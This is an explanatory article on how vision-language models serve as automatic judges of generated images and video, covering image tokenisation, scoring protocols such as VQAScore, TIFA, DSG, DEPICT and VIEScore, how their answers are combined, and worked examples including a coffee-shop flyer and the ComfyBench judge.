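# Vision-language models as judges of generated images and video

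## What a vision-language judge is and what it decides

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI model that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Developers of image and video generators often use one as an automatic judge. They give the VLM a generated image or video and the task it was made for, and the VLM judges whether the output fulfills the task. Human raters can do the same work, but it takes a lot of labor. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025) needed 23,226 human annotations in *GenEval 2* to check eight image generators on a single set of 553 short prompts.

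Here, the generator is the model or system whose output the judge grades. A requirement is anything specified in the task that the output must show or do, such as a specific number of objects, a line of text or a particular order of events.

### From pixels to a verdict

OpenAI's *Image Evals for Image Generation and Editing Use Cases* (2026) works through a complete example. The prompt asks for a print-ready vertical A4 flyer in a warm, minimal style for a coffee shop called Sunrise Coffee. It lists five lines of exact text, including "20% OFF - Mon-Thu", and forbids any other words, prices, web addresses or QR codes. OpenAI's image generator gpt-image-1.5 produces the flyer as a 1024 × 1024 pixel image. A short program then sends the image, the prompt and a list of criteria to GPT-5.2, a general-purpose OpenAI model that accepts images.

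A language model works on tokens, which for text are words or pieces of words, so an image must also be converted into tokens. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a typical design, with a vision encoder, a small network called a merger, and a language model. The encoder cuts the image into small squares, called patches, and computes a list of numbers, or vector, for each. In the preceding Qwen model, according to the *Qwen2.5-VL Technical Report* (2025), patches are 14 pixels apart and the merger combines four neighbours, so one token covers about 28 × 28 pixels. The resulting vectors enter the language model's context "like the embedding of any other token", according to *A failure of Imagination* (2026), and the model then processes the image and the question together.

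How much detail a judge retains from an image depends on the model. OpenAI's documentation on image inputs gives patches of 32 × 32 pixels for GPT-5.2, so the flyer takes 1,024 patches, which a multiplier of 1.2 turns into 1,229 tokens. The older GPT-4o shrinks the same image to 768 × 768, covers it with four tiles and counts 765 tokens. Google's Gemma 3 compresses images further. According to *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026), it divides an 896 × 896 image into 4,096 patches and averages them down to 256 tokens, each representing a block of 56 × 56 pixels. An address in small print at the foot of a flyer can easily be shorter in height than one block. Prompts often specify counts, positions and wording, but OpenAI warns that its vision models may give approximate counts, struggle with precise positions and do better when small text is enlarged.

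The model generates its answer one token at a time. At each step, the language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software picks one. If the answer must be yes or no, a developer can use the probability of "Yes" as a score, as the metric VQAScore does. The score distinguishes a probability of 0.97 from one of 0.55, though both would usually produce the answer "Yes".

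In the flyer case, the program keeps only the written answer. Following its instructions, GPT-5.2 marks instruction following and text rendering as pass or fail, and grades layout, style and visual quality from 0 to 5. The flyer fails overall if it fails either pass/fail item or if any grade is below 3. GPT-5.2 applies these rules itself and returns the overall verdict, and no code recomputes it. GPT-5.2 gave the flyer two passes, three fives and an overall pass, with the explanation that every required line matched exactly.

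OpenAI also asked GPT-5.2 to list every piece of text in the image, then used a few lines of code to compare that list with the required copy. The flyer failed this check because the reference list in the code did not match the prompt. The reference list had bullets and longer dashes where the prompt had hyphens, and it omitted the shop's name. The code therefore reported two lines as missing and three as extra, even though the lines GPT-5.2 transcribed matched the prompt. Anyone comparing the flyer with the prompt would call this a false fail, meaning that the judge rejects an output that people accept.

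The passing verdict may also be wrong. The prompt asked for a vertical A4 page, but the program requested a square file, and the judge's explanation doesn't mention the format. If a print shop would reject the flyer for being square, the verdict was a false pass, meaning that the judge accepted an output that people reject.

### The parts of a judge

Both checks used the same model on the same image, so "GPT-5.2 approved the flyer" does not fully describe what happened. A judge is a VLM together with its instructions, input processing and scoring rule. Changing any of these makes a different judge, and evidence that the old one was reliable may not apply to the new one.

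Changing the model has the most obvious effect. In *When the Judge Acts*, Seo (2026) had VLMs pick the best of several generated images for each of 300 prompts about culturally specific scenes. A 4-billion-parameter judge picked the first image in 49% of calls, compared with 28% expected by chance, and changed its choice on 60% of prompts when Seo reordered the candidates. An 8-billion-parameter judge showed almost no such bias.

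One model can judge different things when given different instructions. *Scaling Properties of Text Conditioning in Visual Generation* (2026) gives GPT-5.4 the same prompt and image in two separate calls. The first call checks for structural defects, counts the fingers on every visible hand, and fails the image for a single clear fault. The second checks whether the image satisfies the prompt. An image that shows exactly the right scene but includes a six-fingered hand should fail the first check and may well pass the second.

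Input processing is everything done to the output before the model receives it, including resizing, cropping and, for video, choosing frames. The newer GPT-6 Astra has a "low" detail setting that fits images within 512 × 512 pixels. At that setting, the coffee flyer would become 256 patches instead of 1,024, even though the model and instructions are the same.

The scoring rule turns answers into a number or a verdict, and its effect can be measured separately. Kamath and colleagues asked the open model Qwen3-VL one question about each object, attribute and relation in a prompt, and took the probability of each correct answer. Compared with human labels, the arithmetic mean of these probabilities reached an AUROC of 93.0%, and the geometric mean of the same probabilities reached 94.5%. AUROC is the chance that a judge scores a random correct image above a random incorrect one, so guessing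 gives 50%. The geometric mean drops sharply when any probability is near zero, which suits a task where one wrong detail makes the whole image wrong.

The scoring rule also includes small decisions in the code. The judge in *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) must answer "yes", "no" or "irrelevant". An "irrelevant" scores 0, and the program treats any answer that it cannot match to one of the three words as "irrelevant", so an image can lose credit because the judge's reply was badly formatted.

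The table below breaks four judges into these parts. Two of them appear here for the first time. *PixelBench* (2026) tests whether language models can draw pixel art, and *WORLDJEN* (Inbasekar, Rom and Shlomovits, 2026) ranks video generators.

| Judge | Model | Instructions | Input | Scoring rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, flyer | GPT-5.2 | Prompt, criteria and five metrics | One image, 1024 × 1024 | Two items must pass; three grades must reach 3 |
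| Kamath and colleagues | Qwen3-VL-8B | One question per detail of the prompt | One image | Geometric mean of answer probabilities |
| *PixelBench* | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Target concept and six dimensions | Pixel art, enlarged | Points out of 100 |
| Inbasekar and colleagues | Gemini 3 Flash | Ten questions per dimension, without the original prompt | About 12, 16 or 32 frames | Mean of scores from 1 to 5 |

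### Requirements, quality, preference, realism and safety

One prompt in *GenEval 2* asks for four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows. If a generator returned a sharp, beautifully lit picture with five bicycles, many people would like it better than a drab picture with four, even though it doesn't match the prompt. OpenAI makes the same point about commercial work, where images that look strong still fail because the text is wrong or an edit has changed something outside its intended area.

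Human raters confuse whether an image or video matches its prompt with whether it is of good quality, unless they are asked about each separately. Kamath and colleagues needed to know only whether each image matched its prompt, but they also asked their annotators about its quality to keep those opinions out of the match ratings. For *Loupe* (2026), a study of agents that generate videos, five raters compared pairs of clips and chose a winner separately for faithfulness, visual correctness, temporal dynamics, aesthetics and overall quality, so a clip could win on aesthetics and still lose on faithfulness.

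Preference models, which developers train on people's choices between images, give a single score that mixes several questions. They often serve as reward models, which supply the score that a generator learns to raise. *GenEval* (2023), the detector-based benchmark that *GenEval 2* updates, objected that such scores combine aesthetics, realism and prompt match. Later experiments show that this mixing affects verdicts. For *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (2026), researchers edited portraits one attribute at a time to make 16,000 test images, and found that preference-trained models favoured attractive faces whatever the caption, even when it was empty.

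The bias is most harmful when a prompt asks for an image that isn't pretty. *Position* (2025), a paper on aesthetic alignment, tested whether reward models could pick the image that better fitted a request for an unconventional look. Most did worse than the general image-text models they were built from, and one, HPSv3, did worse than random guessing. The untuned models could identify the better-fitting image, so the prompts weren't too difficult, and training on general taste is the more likely cause of the failure.

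An image or video can meet the requirements in its prompt and still be unrealistic. *GenEval 2* includes a prompt for a green bagel to the left of a metal flamingo, and an image that meets it shows something nobody has photographed. A video can contain every object and event in its prompt but get motion or physics wrong, for example by showing a glass falling upwards. In *A Survey of AI-Generated Video Evaluation*, Liu, Xiang and colleagues (2024) treated agreement with human perception, including physical plausibility, as a separate criterion from agreement with instructions. Inbasekar and colleagues likewise score instruction adherence, physics, motion and aesthetics in separate groups.

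Safety is separate from prompt match, because an image can meet every requirement of a harmful prompt and still be one that nobody should publish. Safety benchmarks include T2VSafetyBench, which Liu and colleagues list with 4,400 prompts.

Style can still affect the verdict. The flyer prompt rules out a cartoonish look, so a cartoon would break a stated requirement. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) sets a workable rule, instructing the judge to ignore beauty, mood, sharpness and realism unless they affect whether the image visibly meets the prompt's constraints.

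### What earlier measures compute

Before VLM judges, the standard measure of image quality was the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID). It passes a set of real images and a set of generated ones through Inception-V3, an image classifier, and compares the statistics of the resulting features. With μ for the mean and Σ for the covariance of the features, and r and g for real and generated:

FID = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

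This formula does not include the prompt, so FID would stay the same if someone shuffled the generated images and every prompt had the wrong picture. The Fréchet Video Distance (FVD) is the equivalent measure for video, and Inbasekar and colleagues criticise it for rewarding familiar textures while failing to penalise impossible physics. Two other video measures, SSIM and PSNR, compare pixels with a reference video, which a newly invented scene does not have.

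CLIPScore compares an image with its prompt. It uses CLIP, a model that maps images and texts into a shared vector space, and takes the cosine of the angle between the prompt's vector and the image's. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2023) explained in *TIFA* that this score is too coarse because CLIP counts poorly and has trouble with how parts of a scene combine. For their example prompt, a wet dog standing on a beach next to the ocean, an image of a dry dog on the same beach may score nearly as high as a correct image, and the score doesn't show what is wrong. Some researchers had a model caption the image and compared the caption with the prompt, but a caption can leave out the detail in question.

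Object detectors come closest to checking a requirement. *GenEval* runs a detector trained on the object categories in COCO, a large collection of photographs. It counts the objects, uses CLIP to name their colours, and works out their positions from the coordinates of the boxes around them. This handles "two dogs" well enough, but Kamath and colleagues point out that it would probably reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the two boxes overlap too much. A detector also has no category for "wet" or "standing". A VLM needs only a new question to check a new kind of requirement, while a detector-based method needs a new component.

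### From question answering to general-purpose judges

TIFA, an early question-based method for judging generated images, was published in 2023. It used the language model GPT-3 to write questions from the prompt ("Is the dog wet?") and a small visual question-answering model to answer them from the image. The score was the share of correct answers. Hu and colleagues expected the method to become more reliable as answering models improved.

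GPT-4V, OpenAI's first widely available model with vision, arrived later that year and made the separate components optional. A developer could write grading guidelines in plain language and ask one model for scores and reasons. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023) tested this on captions, generated images and edits in *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks*, and found that GPT-4V's scores matched human ratings of relevance better than ratings of visual clarity. Its successor, GPT-4o, became a common choice. Kamath and colleagues name four benchmarks from 2024 and 2025 that rely on it, but they advise against this because OpenAI keeps the model closed, changes it and may withdraw it, which makes old scores hard to reproduce.

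By late 2026 researchers were using a much wider range of judges. Gemini 3.1 Pro compares the clips in *Loupe*. In *YANAMI* (2026), a benchmark of multi-turn image interaction, Qwen-3.8-Flash-Next gives the scores, with GPT-5.6 Sol as a cross-check. *Code2Video-Compass* (2026) tests models that make videos by writing code. Its judge, Gemini 3.8 Flash, grades instruction following and overall video quality separately. Gemini 3.8 Flash is also one of the models tested, so it grades some of its own videos.

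## Four ways to turn requirements into a score

After choosing a VLM, a developer has to decide what to ask it about each output and how to turn the answers into a score. Most judges follow one of four protocols: a single question about the whole prompt, a list of small questions, a numerical rating with reasons, or a comparison of two outputs. In the table, N is the number of small questions.

| Protocol | Input | Output | Cost | Typical weakness |
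|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holistic question | Whole prompt, one image | Probability of "Yes" | One very short answer per image | Can miss a wrong detail, and doesn't show which detail is wrong |
| Atomic checks | N questions written from the prompt, one image | N answers and a combined score | Writing the questions once per prompt, then N short answers per image | Covers only what the questions ask about |
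| Rating with reasons | Prompt, criteria, one image and any source images | Numbers on a scale, with an explanation | One longer answer per image | The numbers have no fixed meaning |
| Comparison | Prompt, two images | A preferred image, or a tie | One answer per pair, or two if the judge sees both orders | Doesn't establish whether either image meets the prompt |

### A single question about the whole prompt

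Lin, Pathak and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Text-to-Visual Generation with Image-to-Text Generation*, proposed VQAScore, the best-known holistic question. For an image i and a prompt t, the score is:

VQAScore(i, t) = P("Yes" | i, "Does this figure show '{t}'? Please answer yes or no.")

The software replaces {t} with the whole prompt, gives the model the image and the question, and reads the probability that the next token is "Yes". This takes a single pass through the model, but it requires access to token probabilities. Anyone running an open model has them, but a service that returns only text does not provide them.

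Lin and colleagues kept the prompt whole because splitting it can destroy its meaning. One of their prompts was "someone talks on the phone happily while another person sits angrily". A method that splits prompts turned this into questions such as "is the someone happy?" and "is there another person?", and an image with the two moods swapped could pass both.

They also trained their own model, CLIP-FlanT5. In most VLMs the image tokens come before the question, so the question can't affect how the model represents the image. In CLIP-FlanT5 the image and the question can each affect how the other is represented. This design mattered less once general-purpose models improved. *DEPICT* (Ramos, Silva and colleagues, 2026) replaced CLIP-FlanT5 with the small open model Qwen3-VL-4B and changed nothing else. On GenAI-Bench, a set of 1,600 prompts with human ratings that Lin and colleagues had introduced,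 the rank correlation between VQAScore and the ratings rose from 0.553 to 0.628.

A developer can't tell from a low VQAScore which part of the prompt the image got wrong. If an image for the *GenEval 2* prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" scores 0.3, the number of bicycles may be wrong, or the cows may look alive. The score is a probability, but it can be nearly binary. When Ramos and colleagues used Qwen3-VL-4B, most images scored close to 0 or 1, which makes it hard to rank several good images.

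### A list of atomic checks

An atomic check is a question about one object, attribute, count, relation or event. In TIFA, a language model extracts the elements of the prompt and writes two questions about each. For "three" in "a photo of three dogs", these are "are there three dogs?", with the expected answer yes, and "how many dogs are there?", with the choices 1 to 4. A question-answering model answers every question from the prompt alone, and TIFA drops any question where this answer differs from the expected one. Hu and colleagues reviewed 1,000 of the remaining questions and found seven unreasonable. Their benchmark averages 6.3 questions per prompt.

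The score is the fraction of questions that the judge answers as expected:

TIFA = (1/N) Σ 1[âᵢ = aᵢ]

Here aᵢ is the answer expected from the prompt, âᵢ is the answer the judge gives from the image, and the bracket equals 1 if they match and 0 if they don't.

The quality of this score depends on the questions. For the prompt about a wet dog on a beach next to the ocean, the language model wrote "What type of place is this?" twice, once expecting "beach" and once expecting "ocean". The filter is meant to catch such cases, but it doesn't remove questions that are merely redundant, so a requirement covered by two questions counts twice. *Davidsonian Scene Graph* (Cho, Hu and colleagues, 2023) sets out four conditions for a good list. Each question should cover a single fact, no two questions should cover the same fact, the list should contain everything in the prompt and nothing else, and the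 judge should skip questions that no longer make sense.

DSG uses a language model to break the prompt into a list of small facts, turn each fact into a yes/no question, and record which questions depend on which. Experts who reviewed the questions for 30 prompts rated 96.5% of DSG's questions as atomic and 97.5% as unique, compared with 78.5% and 65.4% of TIFA's.

A list in this style has seven checks for the bicycles and cows. The last column gives invented probabilities for an image that is correct except that it shows four cows.

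| Check | Depends on | Probability of "Yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Are there bicycles? | – | 0.95 |
| Are there four bicycles? | Bicycles | 0.95 |
| Are the bicycles white? | Bicycles | 0.95 |
| Are there cows? | – | 0.95 |
| Are there three cows? | Cows | 0.10 |
| Are the cows plastic? | Cows | 0.95 |
| Are the bicycles in front of the cows? | Bicycles and cows | 0.95 |

The questions have dependencies because VLMs contradict themselves. Cho and colleagues found that a model may answer that an image contains no motorcycle and then answer that the motorcycle is blue. Suppose a generator leaves out the bicycles but gets the cows right. A judge that answers that there are no bicycles, but also that they are white and stand in front of the cows, would give the image five out of seven, or 0.71. With dependencies, the judge skips the three questions that presuppose bicycles.

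The developer must then decide how to count the skipped questions. If they are left out, the image passes three of the remaining four checks and scores 0.75, which is higher than before. If they count as failures, it scores three out of seven, or 0.43. Skipping removes the contradictory answers, but it lowers the bad image's score only if skipped questions count as failures.

A judge model can answer a well-written question wrongly. Cho and colleagues had people answer the DSG questions for images from three generators, and the best of their judge models, Google's PaLI, agreed with people on 73.8% of questions. Agreement was 83.6% on colours, 67.4% on counts and 13.7% on text inside the image. Newer VLMs read text far better than PaLI did in 2023, but judges can still be much more reliable on some kinds of question than on others, and an average over a long list can hide a question that the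 judge mostly gets wrong.

### Combining the answers

The seven answers about the bicycles and cows can produce quite different scores. TIFA's rule turns each probability into a yes or a no and counts six correct answers out of seven, which gives 0.86. Soft-TIFA, the version that Kamath and colleagues built for *GenEval 2*, keeps the probabilities. If pᵢ is the probability that the judge assigns to the correct answer to question i, the two forms of the score are:

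Arithmetic mean = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Geometric mean = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

With six probabilities of 0.95 and one of 0.10, the arithmetic mean is 0.83 and the geometric mean is 0.69. The image fails under an all-must-pass rule with a threshold of 0.5, because one probability is below the threshold.

The arithmetic mean estimates the share of details that are right, which helps identify what a generator does badly but is a poor guide to whether an image is usable. In the human study for *GenEval 2*, the best generator, Qwen-Image with rewritten prompts, got 85.3% of the individual details right but only 35.8% of the prompts entirely right. The second figure is much lower because each prompt contains three to ten details, all of which must be right. If each detail had an independent 85.3% chance of being right, about 38% of such prompts would be entirely right, close to what the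 annotators found.

The geometric mean is the better guide to whether an image meets every requirement in its prompt, but it isn't the percentage of images that do. For images from Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, it averaged 44.6%, while people judged 31.0% of the images fully correct.

A single low score also lowers the geometric mean less as the list of checks gets longer. With one check at 0.10 and the rest at 0.95, the mean is 0.45 for a prompt with three checks and 0.76 for a prompt with ten. A developer who set the pass mark at 0.7 would reject the first image and accept the second, though each has one fault. Ranking images made for the same prompt avoids this problem, because they are all scored on the same checks.

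An all-must-pass rule treats every fault alike, so it fits tasks in which a single error makes the output unusable. Its drawback is that it compounds the judge's own errors. Suppose a judge answers each check correctly with probability a, independently of the others. An image that meets all N requirements then passes with probability:

P(pass) = a^N

If the judge is right on 95% of checks (a = 0.95) and each image gets 10 checks (N = 10), a perfect image passes them all with probability 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so a generator that never makes a mistake scores about 60%. To pass 95% of perfect images, the judge would have to be right on about 99.5% of checks.

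The same rule rarely passes a bad image. An image with one fault passes only if the judge misses that fault and gets the other nine checks right, which happens about 3% of the time (0.05 × 0.95⁹). So a strict rule produces many false fails and few false passes, as long as the judge is equally accurate on present and absent details. A judge with a yes-bias, meaning a tendency to answer yes without evidence, produces more false passes and fewer false fails.

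The weakest assumption in this calculation is that errors are independent. A judge that misreads a crowded or dark image will probably get several checks wrong at once. When errors cluster this way, fewer images are affected, so between 60% and 95% of perfect images would pass. The calculation still gives a good reason to measure a judge on whole prompts, because its accuracy on them may be much lower than its 95% accuracy on individual checks.

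Keeping the probabilities reduces this problem. If the judge gives a perfect image 0.95 on nine checks and 0.45 on the tenth, the strict rule fails the image. The geometric mean of the ten probabilities is 0.88, so the image stays near the top of a ranking and a developer can send it to a person for a second look.

### Questions whose correct answer is no

DSG and Soft-TIFA both treat "yes" as the correct answer to every question. This works when a prompt asks for an object, such as a bicycle or a cow, but fails when it says that something should be absent. For example, the prompt "a clown without a balloon" may produce the question "Is there a balloon?". If the generator follows the prompt, the judge answers "no" and the correct image loses credit.

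DEPICT, which Ramos and colleagues published in October 2026, removes the fixed answer. The same VLM answers each question twice, once from the image and once from the prompt with the image removed. Write v_yes and v_no for the probabilities of each answer from the image, and t_yes and t_no for those from the prompt. The score for a question is the probability that the two answers agree:

agreement = (v_yes × t_yes) + (v_no × t_no)

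For a correct picture of the clown, the model might give "yes" a probability of 0.05 when it answers from the image and 0.02 when it answers from the prompt, with the rest on "no". Scoring by the probability of "yes" would give the question 0.05. The agreement score is 0.05 × 0.02 + 0.95 × 0.98, or about 0.93.

Each question then gets a weight, |t_yes − t_no|, which is close to 1 when the prompt settles the answer and close to 0 when it leaves the answer open. A question about the colour of the clown's shoes would get very little weight. DEPICT takes the weighted average of the agreement scores, then averages it equally with VQAScore.

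Ramos and colleagues tested the agreement rule on NegBench, which pairs each of 5,914 photographs with four captions, many of which say that something is absent. The judge has to give the correct caption the highest score, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With the open model Qwen3.5-27B and the same questions, accuracy rose from 19% under the fixed "yes" to 88% under the agreement rule.

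Most of that gain comes from correcting errors that the checklist itself introduced. VQAScore reached 85% on the same test because its single question contains the whole caption, including the "no" or "without". Negation is also much rarer on the other four benchmarks in the study, where at most 4% of the questions had "no" as the expected answer.

DEPICT, which combines the agreement score with VQAScore, also matches human ratings better than either score alone. On GenAI-Bench, its rank correlation with those ratings was 0.720, compared with 0.698 for VQAScore and 0.671 for the agreement score. The two component scores ordered 19% of image pairs differently, and DEPICT ordered 60% of those pairs correctly, compared with 53% for VQAScore and 47% for the agreement score. A holistic question and a checklist therefore catch partly different faults, and running both is a reasonable default for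 a developer with the budget for both.

Running time grows more slowly than the number of passes through the model. On GenAI-Bench, VQAScore needs one pass per image, Soft-TIFA about 6.5 and DEPICT about 12.9. On one Nvidia B300 chip, they took 0.10, 0.36 and 0.49 seconds per image. Writing the questions takes most of the time, while each answer is a single token. Someone choosing among many images for one prompt can also reuse the questions and the answers drawn from the prompt, so the model only has to answer the visual questions for each further image.

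Because one model gives both answers, DEPICT can't detect an assumption that affects both. If the model associates a certain object with a certain kind of scene, it may infer the object from the prompt and wrongly report it in the image, and the two answers will count as agreement. Ramos and colleagues suggest using a different model for each answer, which would mean hosting two. Averaging with VQAScore doesn't fix errors of perception either. In one of their failed cases, the correct caption stated that no bottle was visible, but the model wrongly detected one when answering both the small question and the holistic one.

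### A numerical rating with reasons

A developer can also give a VLM a rubric. *VIEScore* (2023) does this for image generation and editing, using a prompt that describes the task and the criteria. The judge gives scores from 0 to 10 with a short rationale. The criteria cover semantic consistency (how well the image follows the prompt or editing instructions) and perceptual quality (whether it looks natural and free of artefacts). To assess the consistency of an edit, the judge scores how well the edit succeeded and, separately, whether the generator changed more of the picture than it should have.

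*VIEScore* takes the lowest score in each group and combines the two with a geometric mean:

Overall = √(lowest consistency score × lowest quality score)

Taking the minimum is strict: an edit that succeeds but ruins the background gets the background's score. The overall score is less suitable for checking requirements. If the picture with four cows gets 7 for consistency and its lower quality score is 9, its overall score is √(7 × 9), or 7.9. A picture that matches the prompt exactly but has visible artefacts might get 10 for consistency and 6 for quality, which gives √(10 × 6), or 7.7, so the picture that breaks the prompt scores higher. A developer who wants to know whether an output meets its requirements should use the consistency score alone.

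A score of 7 doesn't by itself determine whether an image passes, because one judge may deduct three points for an extra cow and another may deduct one. The developer has to choose a pass mark by comparing scores with human verdicts, and choose it again after changing the model. A checklist has thresholds too, but each of its answers refers to something visible in the image.

A rating can cover requirements that are hard to split up, such as "a warm, minimal style", and the judge's explanation helps a developer see why an image lost points. With GPT-4o as the judge, *VIEScore* reports a rank correlation with human ratings of about 0.4, compared with 0.45 between the human raters. The judge did worse on edits than on images made from scratch. The experiments cost about $500 in commercial model fees.

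A judge model's explanation can influence its score only if the model writes the explanation first. If the explanation comes afterwards, it can only justify the score the model has already given.

Reasoning before an answer also has a drawback. When Ramos and colleagues let Qwen3.5-27B reason before each yes or no, its probabilities moved towards 0 and 1, which produced more ties. Reasoning made DEPICT worse at ranking many images by degree, and its correlation with human ratings on a subset of GenAI-Bench fell from 0.727 to 0.677. Reasoning did help with hard individual decisions, raising DEPICT's accuracy from 74.5% to 80% on Winoground, a test of matching two images to two captions that use the same words in a different order.

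### A comparison of two outputs

In a comparison, the judge sees the prompt and two images and picks the image that fits the prompt better, sometimes with the option of a tie. This removes the need to define what a score of 7 means. Comparisons suit a developer who wants to know whether a new version of a generator is better than the old one, or which of several images to keep.

A comparison shows only which output is better. If one image shows five white bicycles and the other shows a single bicycle and no cows, the judge should prefer the first, but both fail the prompt. A generator can win most of its comparisons without ever meeting the requirements. Developers who need to know whether each output is acceptable have to add another protocol.

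The number of comparisons also grows quickly with the number of generators. Comparing every pair of n generators takes n(n − 1)/2 calls per prompt, so eight generators need 28 calls, whereas rating each one separately needs eight. Showing every pair in both orders doubles the 28 calls to 56, but is worth doing because some judges favour one position, as the smaller judge in Seo's experiment did. Developers can make fewer calls by comparing only some pairs and estimating a rating for each generator from its wins and losses, for example with the Bradley-Terry model.

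*VIEScore* reports that a judge has trouble with multiple images and cannot distinguish nearly identical ones. This is a serious weakness for comparisons, since the outputs of two good generators often differ only in a detail. Scoring each image separately and comparing the scores avoids both problems, but any errors in the scores carry over into the comparison.

### What a checklist leaves out

An image can pass every check on a list and still be wrong. If the picture of bicycles and cows also contained an elephant, it would still pass all seven checks, because the questions are supposed to cover only the contents of the prompt. VQAScore has the same gap, because the image would still show four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows.

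People don't always overlook such additions. One of Cho and colleagues' prompts asks for a sign that says "no dogs", with a smiling dog on it. When asked whether the sign in one image says "no dogs", the judge answered yes but people answered no. According to Cho and colleagues, people took the question to mean whether the sign says *only* "no dogs".

Adding a question about unwanted content is difficult because every generated image contains things that its prompt doesn't mention, such as a sky or a floor, and most of them are welcome. If the task forbids a particular kind of addition, such as extra text on the coffee flyer, the judge can look for it directly. In editing, the source image shows what should have stayed the same, so *VIEScore* can score unnecessary changes.

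Splitting a prompt can also lose the relations between its parts. Hosseini, Izadi and colleagues (2025) argue that question-based measures are closer to human judgment than CLIPScore but still don't fully cover how the parts of a scene combine. Ramos and colleagues measured one form of this problem by using DSG's method to write questions for the paired captions in Winoground. For 13% of the pairs, both captions produced exactly the same questions, so even a perfectly accurate judge couldn't use the answers to tell those two captions apart. When the language model wrote questions directly from the full caption, 0.5% of pairs had identical questions.

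Templates can prevent such losses when the developer controls the prompts. Kamath and colleagues generate the prompts and questions of *GenEval 2* from the same templates, so every detail in a prompt has a matching question. Prompts from real users have no template, so someone has to check whether the list of questions is complete.

Figurative language is a harder case because a checklist can test for the wrong thing. *Presence Is Not Faithfulness* (Ma, Yang and Chen, 2026) gives the example "The island was shaped like a fat dragon standing up". The picture should show an island, and the dragon should affect only its shape. A checklist written from the words may well include "Is there a dragon?", and so reward an image of a dragon standing in the sea.

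To measure this error, Ma and colleagues collected 1,930 figurative prompts in Chinese, English, Japanese and Arabic, and labelled the real subject and the figurative object in each. Their metric, V-Score, asks four multiple-choice questions about an image:

- Is the real subject still there? (weight 0.30)
- Does the image avoid showing the figurative object as a thing? (0.30)
- Is the scene coherent? (0.20)
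- Does the figurative meaning come across? (0.20)

Each answer earns between 0 and 3 points, which the metric rescales and adds up to a score out of 100.

They tested five image generators on 193 of the prompts, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. More than 70% of the images got full marks on the subject, on coherence and on meaning. Only 33.6% got full marks for leaving out the figurative object, and 57.9% got 0 or 1 point. The average V-Scores, between 77 and 79, make this failure look mild. An image still scores 70 when the figurative object is the centre of the scene and everything else is perfect, because the other three answers make up for it in the weighted average.

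Ma and colleagues then compared V-Score with a TIFA-style checklist, for which GPT-5.5 wrote five questions from each of 40 prompts. The checklist gave 168 of the 200 images a perfect score. It ranked GPT-Image-2 first and Grok Imagine last, while V-Score ranked Grok Imagine first and GPT-Image-2 fourth. Across the images, the rank correlation between the two scores was practically zero (−0.042).

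That figure partly reflects how easy the checklist was, since a measure that gives 84% of images the same score can't correlate strongly with anything. The high number of perfect scores is more informative, because it shows that the checklist found almost nothing wrong on these prompts, while V-Score found frequent errors of a kind that people also recognise. When 12 participants answered the same four questions about 30 images, their average scores had a rank correlation of 0.94 with GPT-5.5's. The sample is small, and because participants were given the questions, the result shows only that the judge answers them much as people do, not that people would have chosen the same questions or weights.

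V-Score also depends on labels that ordinary prompts don't have. A language model drafted its questions from the labelled subject and figurative object, and human annotators then checked and revised them. To judge images made from arbitrary prompts, a developer would first need a model to decide which words describe things that should appear in the picture. If that model made a mistake, the list would include a wrong requirement, and a judge that answered more accurately would only make the wrong verdict more certain.

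## Writing the judge's instructions for each kind of task

A judge needs only the prompt to assess the picture of bicycles and cows. Many other tasks start from existing material, such as a photograph to edit or a video to smooth. The judge needs to see that material too, because it can't tell from the result alone what has changed. It also needs instructions about what should change and what should stay the same. Xue, Lu and colleagues (2024) wrote such instructions for GPT-4o in *ComfyBench*, and later researchers have reused them.

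### The ComfyBench judge

ComfyUI is an open-source program in which people build image and video workflows by connecting components called nodes. For example, one node loads a model, another takes the prompt, and another enlarges the picture. ComfyBench tests whether an AI agent can build a suitable workflow from a written task. An agent can solve 100 of the 200 tasks by slightly changing one of 20 tutorial workflows, and another 60 by combining several. The remaining 40, called creative tasks, have no tutorial to imitate.

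The benchmark reports a pass rate and a resolve rate. The pass rate is the share of tasks for which the ComfyUI server runs the agent's workflow to the end and returns a success message. The resolve rate is the share for which GPT-4o judges that the resulting image or video meets every requirement. A workflow that draws a cat when the task is to draw a ship would count towards the pass rate but not the resolve rate. ComfyAgent, the agent that Xue and colleagues built on GPT-4o, passed 112 tasks and resolved 65, so the judge rejected the output of 47 workflows that had run without error.

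Xue and colleagues wrote a separate prompt template for each combination of input and output. The text-to-image template has five parts:

1. It gives GPT-4o the role of an expert in image and video generation who is evaluating a text-to-image task.
2. It instructs GPT-4o to tolerate low quality and focus on consistency with the task.
3. It supplies the task, the image and the image's actual resolution.
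4. It asks for an analysis of whether the image meets each key point, and includes a short sample analysis.
5. It asks for a final judgment of True or False.

One task asks for a high-quality watercolour of a ship in the right half of the picture, with sea filling the rest. GPT-4o's analysis confirmed the ship, the sea and the watercolour style, but placed the ship in the centre and ended in False. This works like a checklist on which every item must pass, except that GPT-4o chooses the items. If it overlooks a requirement, readers can't tell from the verdict. For example, the ship task asked for a "high-quality image", but the analysis doesn't mention quality.

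The instruction to tolerate low quality may explain that. It keeps the judge from rejecting a correct picture for being ugly, but it conflicts with many ComfyBench tasks that ask for a high-quality result. One task is to remove a fork from a table full of dishes without leaving visible artefacts. A smear where the fork was would break that requirement, yet a judge told to tolerate low quality might accept it. The rule in *DynT2I-Eval* avoids the conflict by telling the judge to ignore quality unless it affects a stated constraint.

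Xue and colleagues compared GPT-4o's answers with people's on 70 results. ComfyAgent had produced 50 of them, and the researchers made the other 20 by hand for tasks that ComfyAgent had not completed. People filled in 28 questionnaires of 20 yes/no questions each, which gave eight answers for each result, and GPT-4o also answered eight times for each. The researchers averaged each set of eight and compared the 70 pairs of averages. Kendall's tau was 0.645, Spearman's rho was 0.737, and Pearson's r, which measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, was 0.764.

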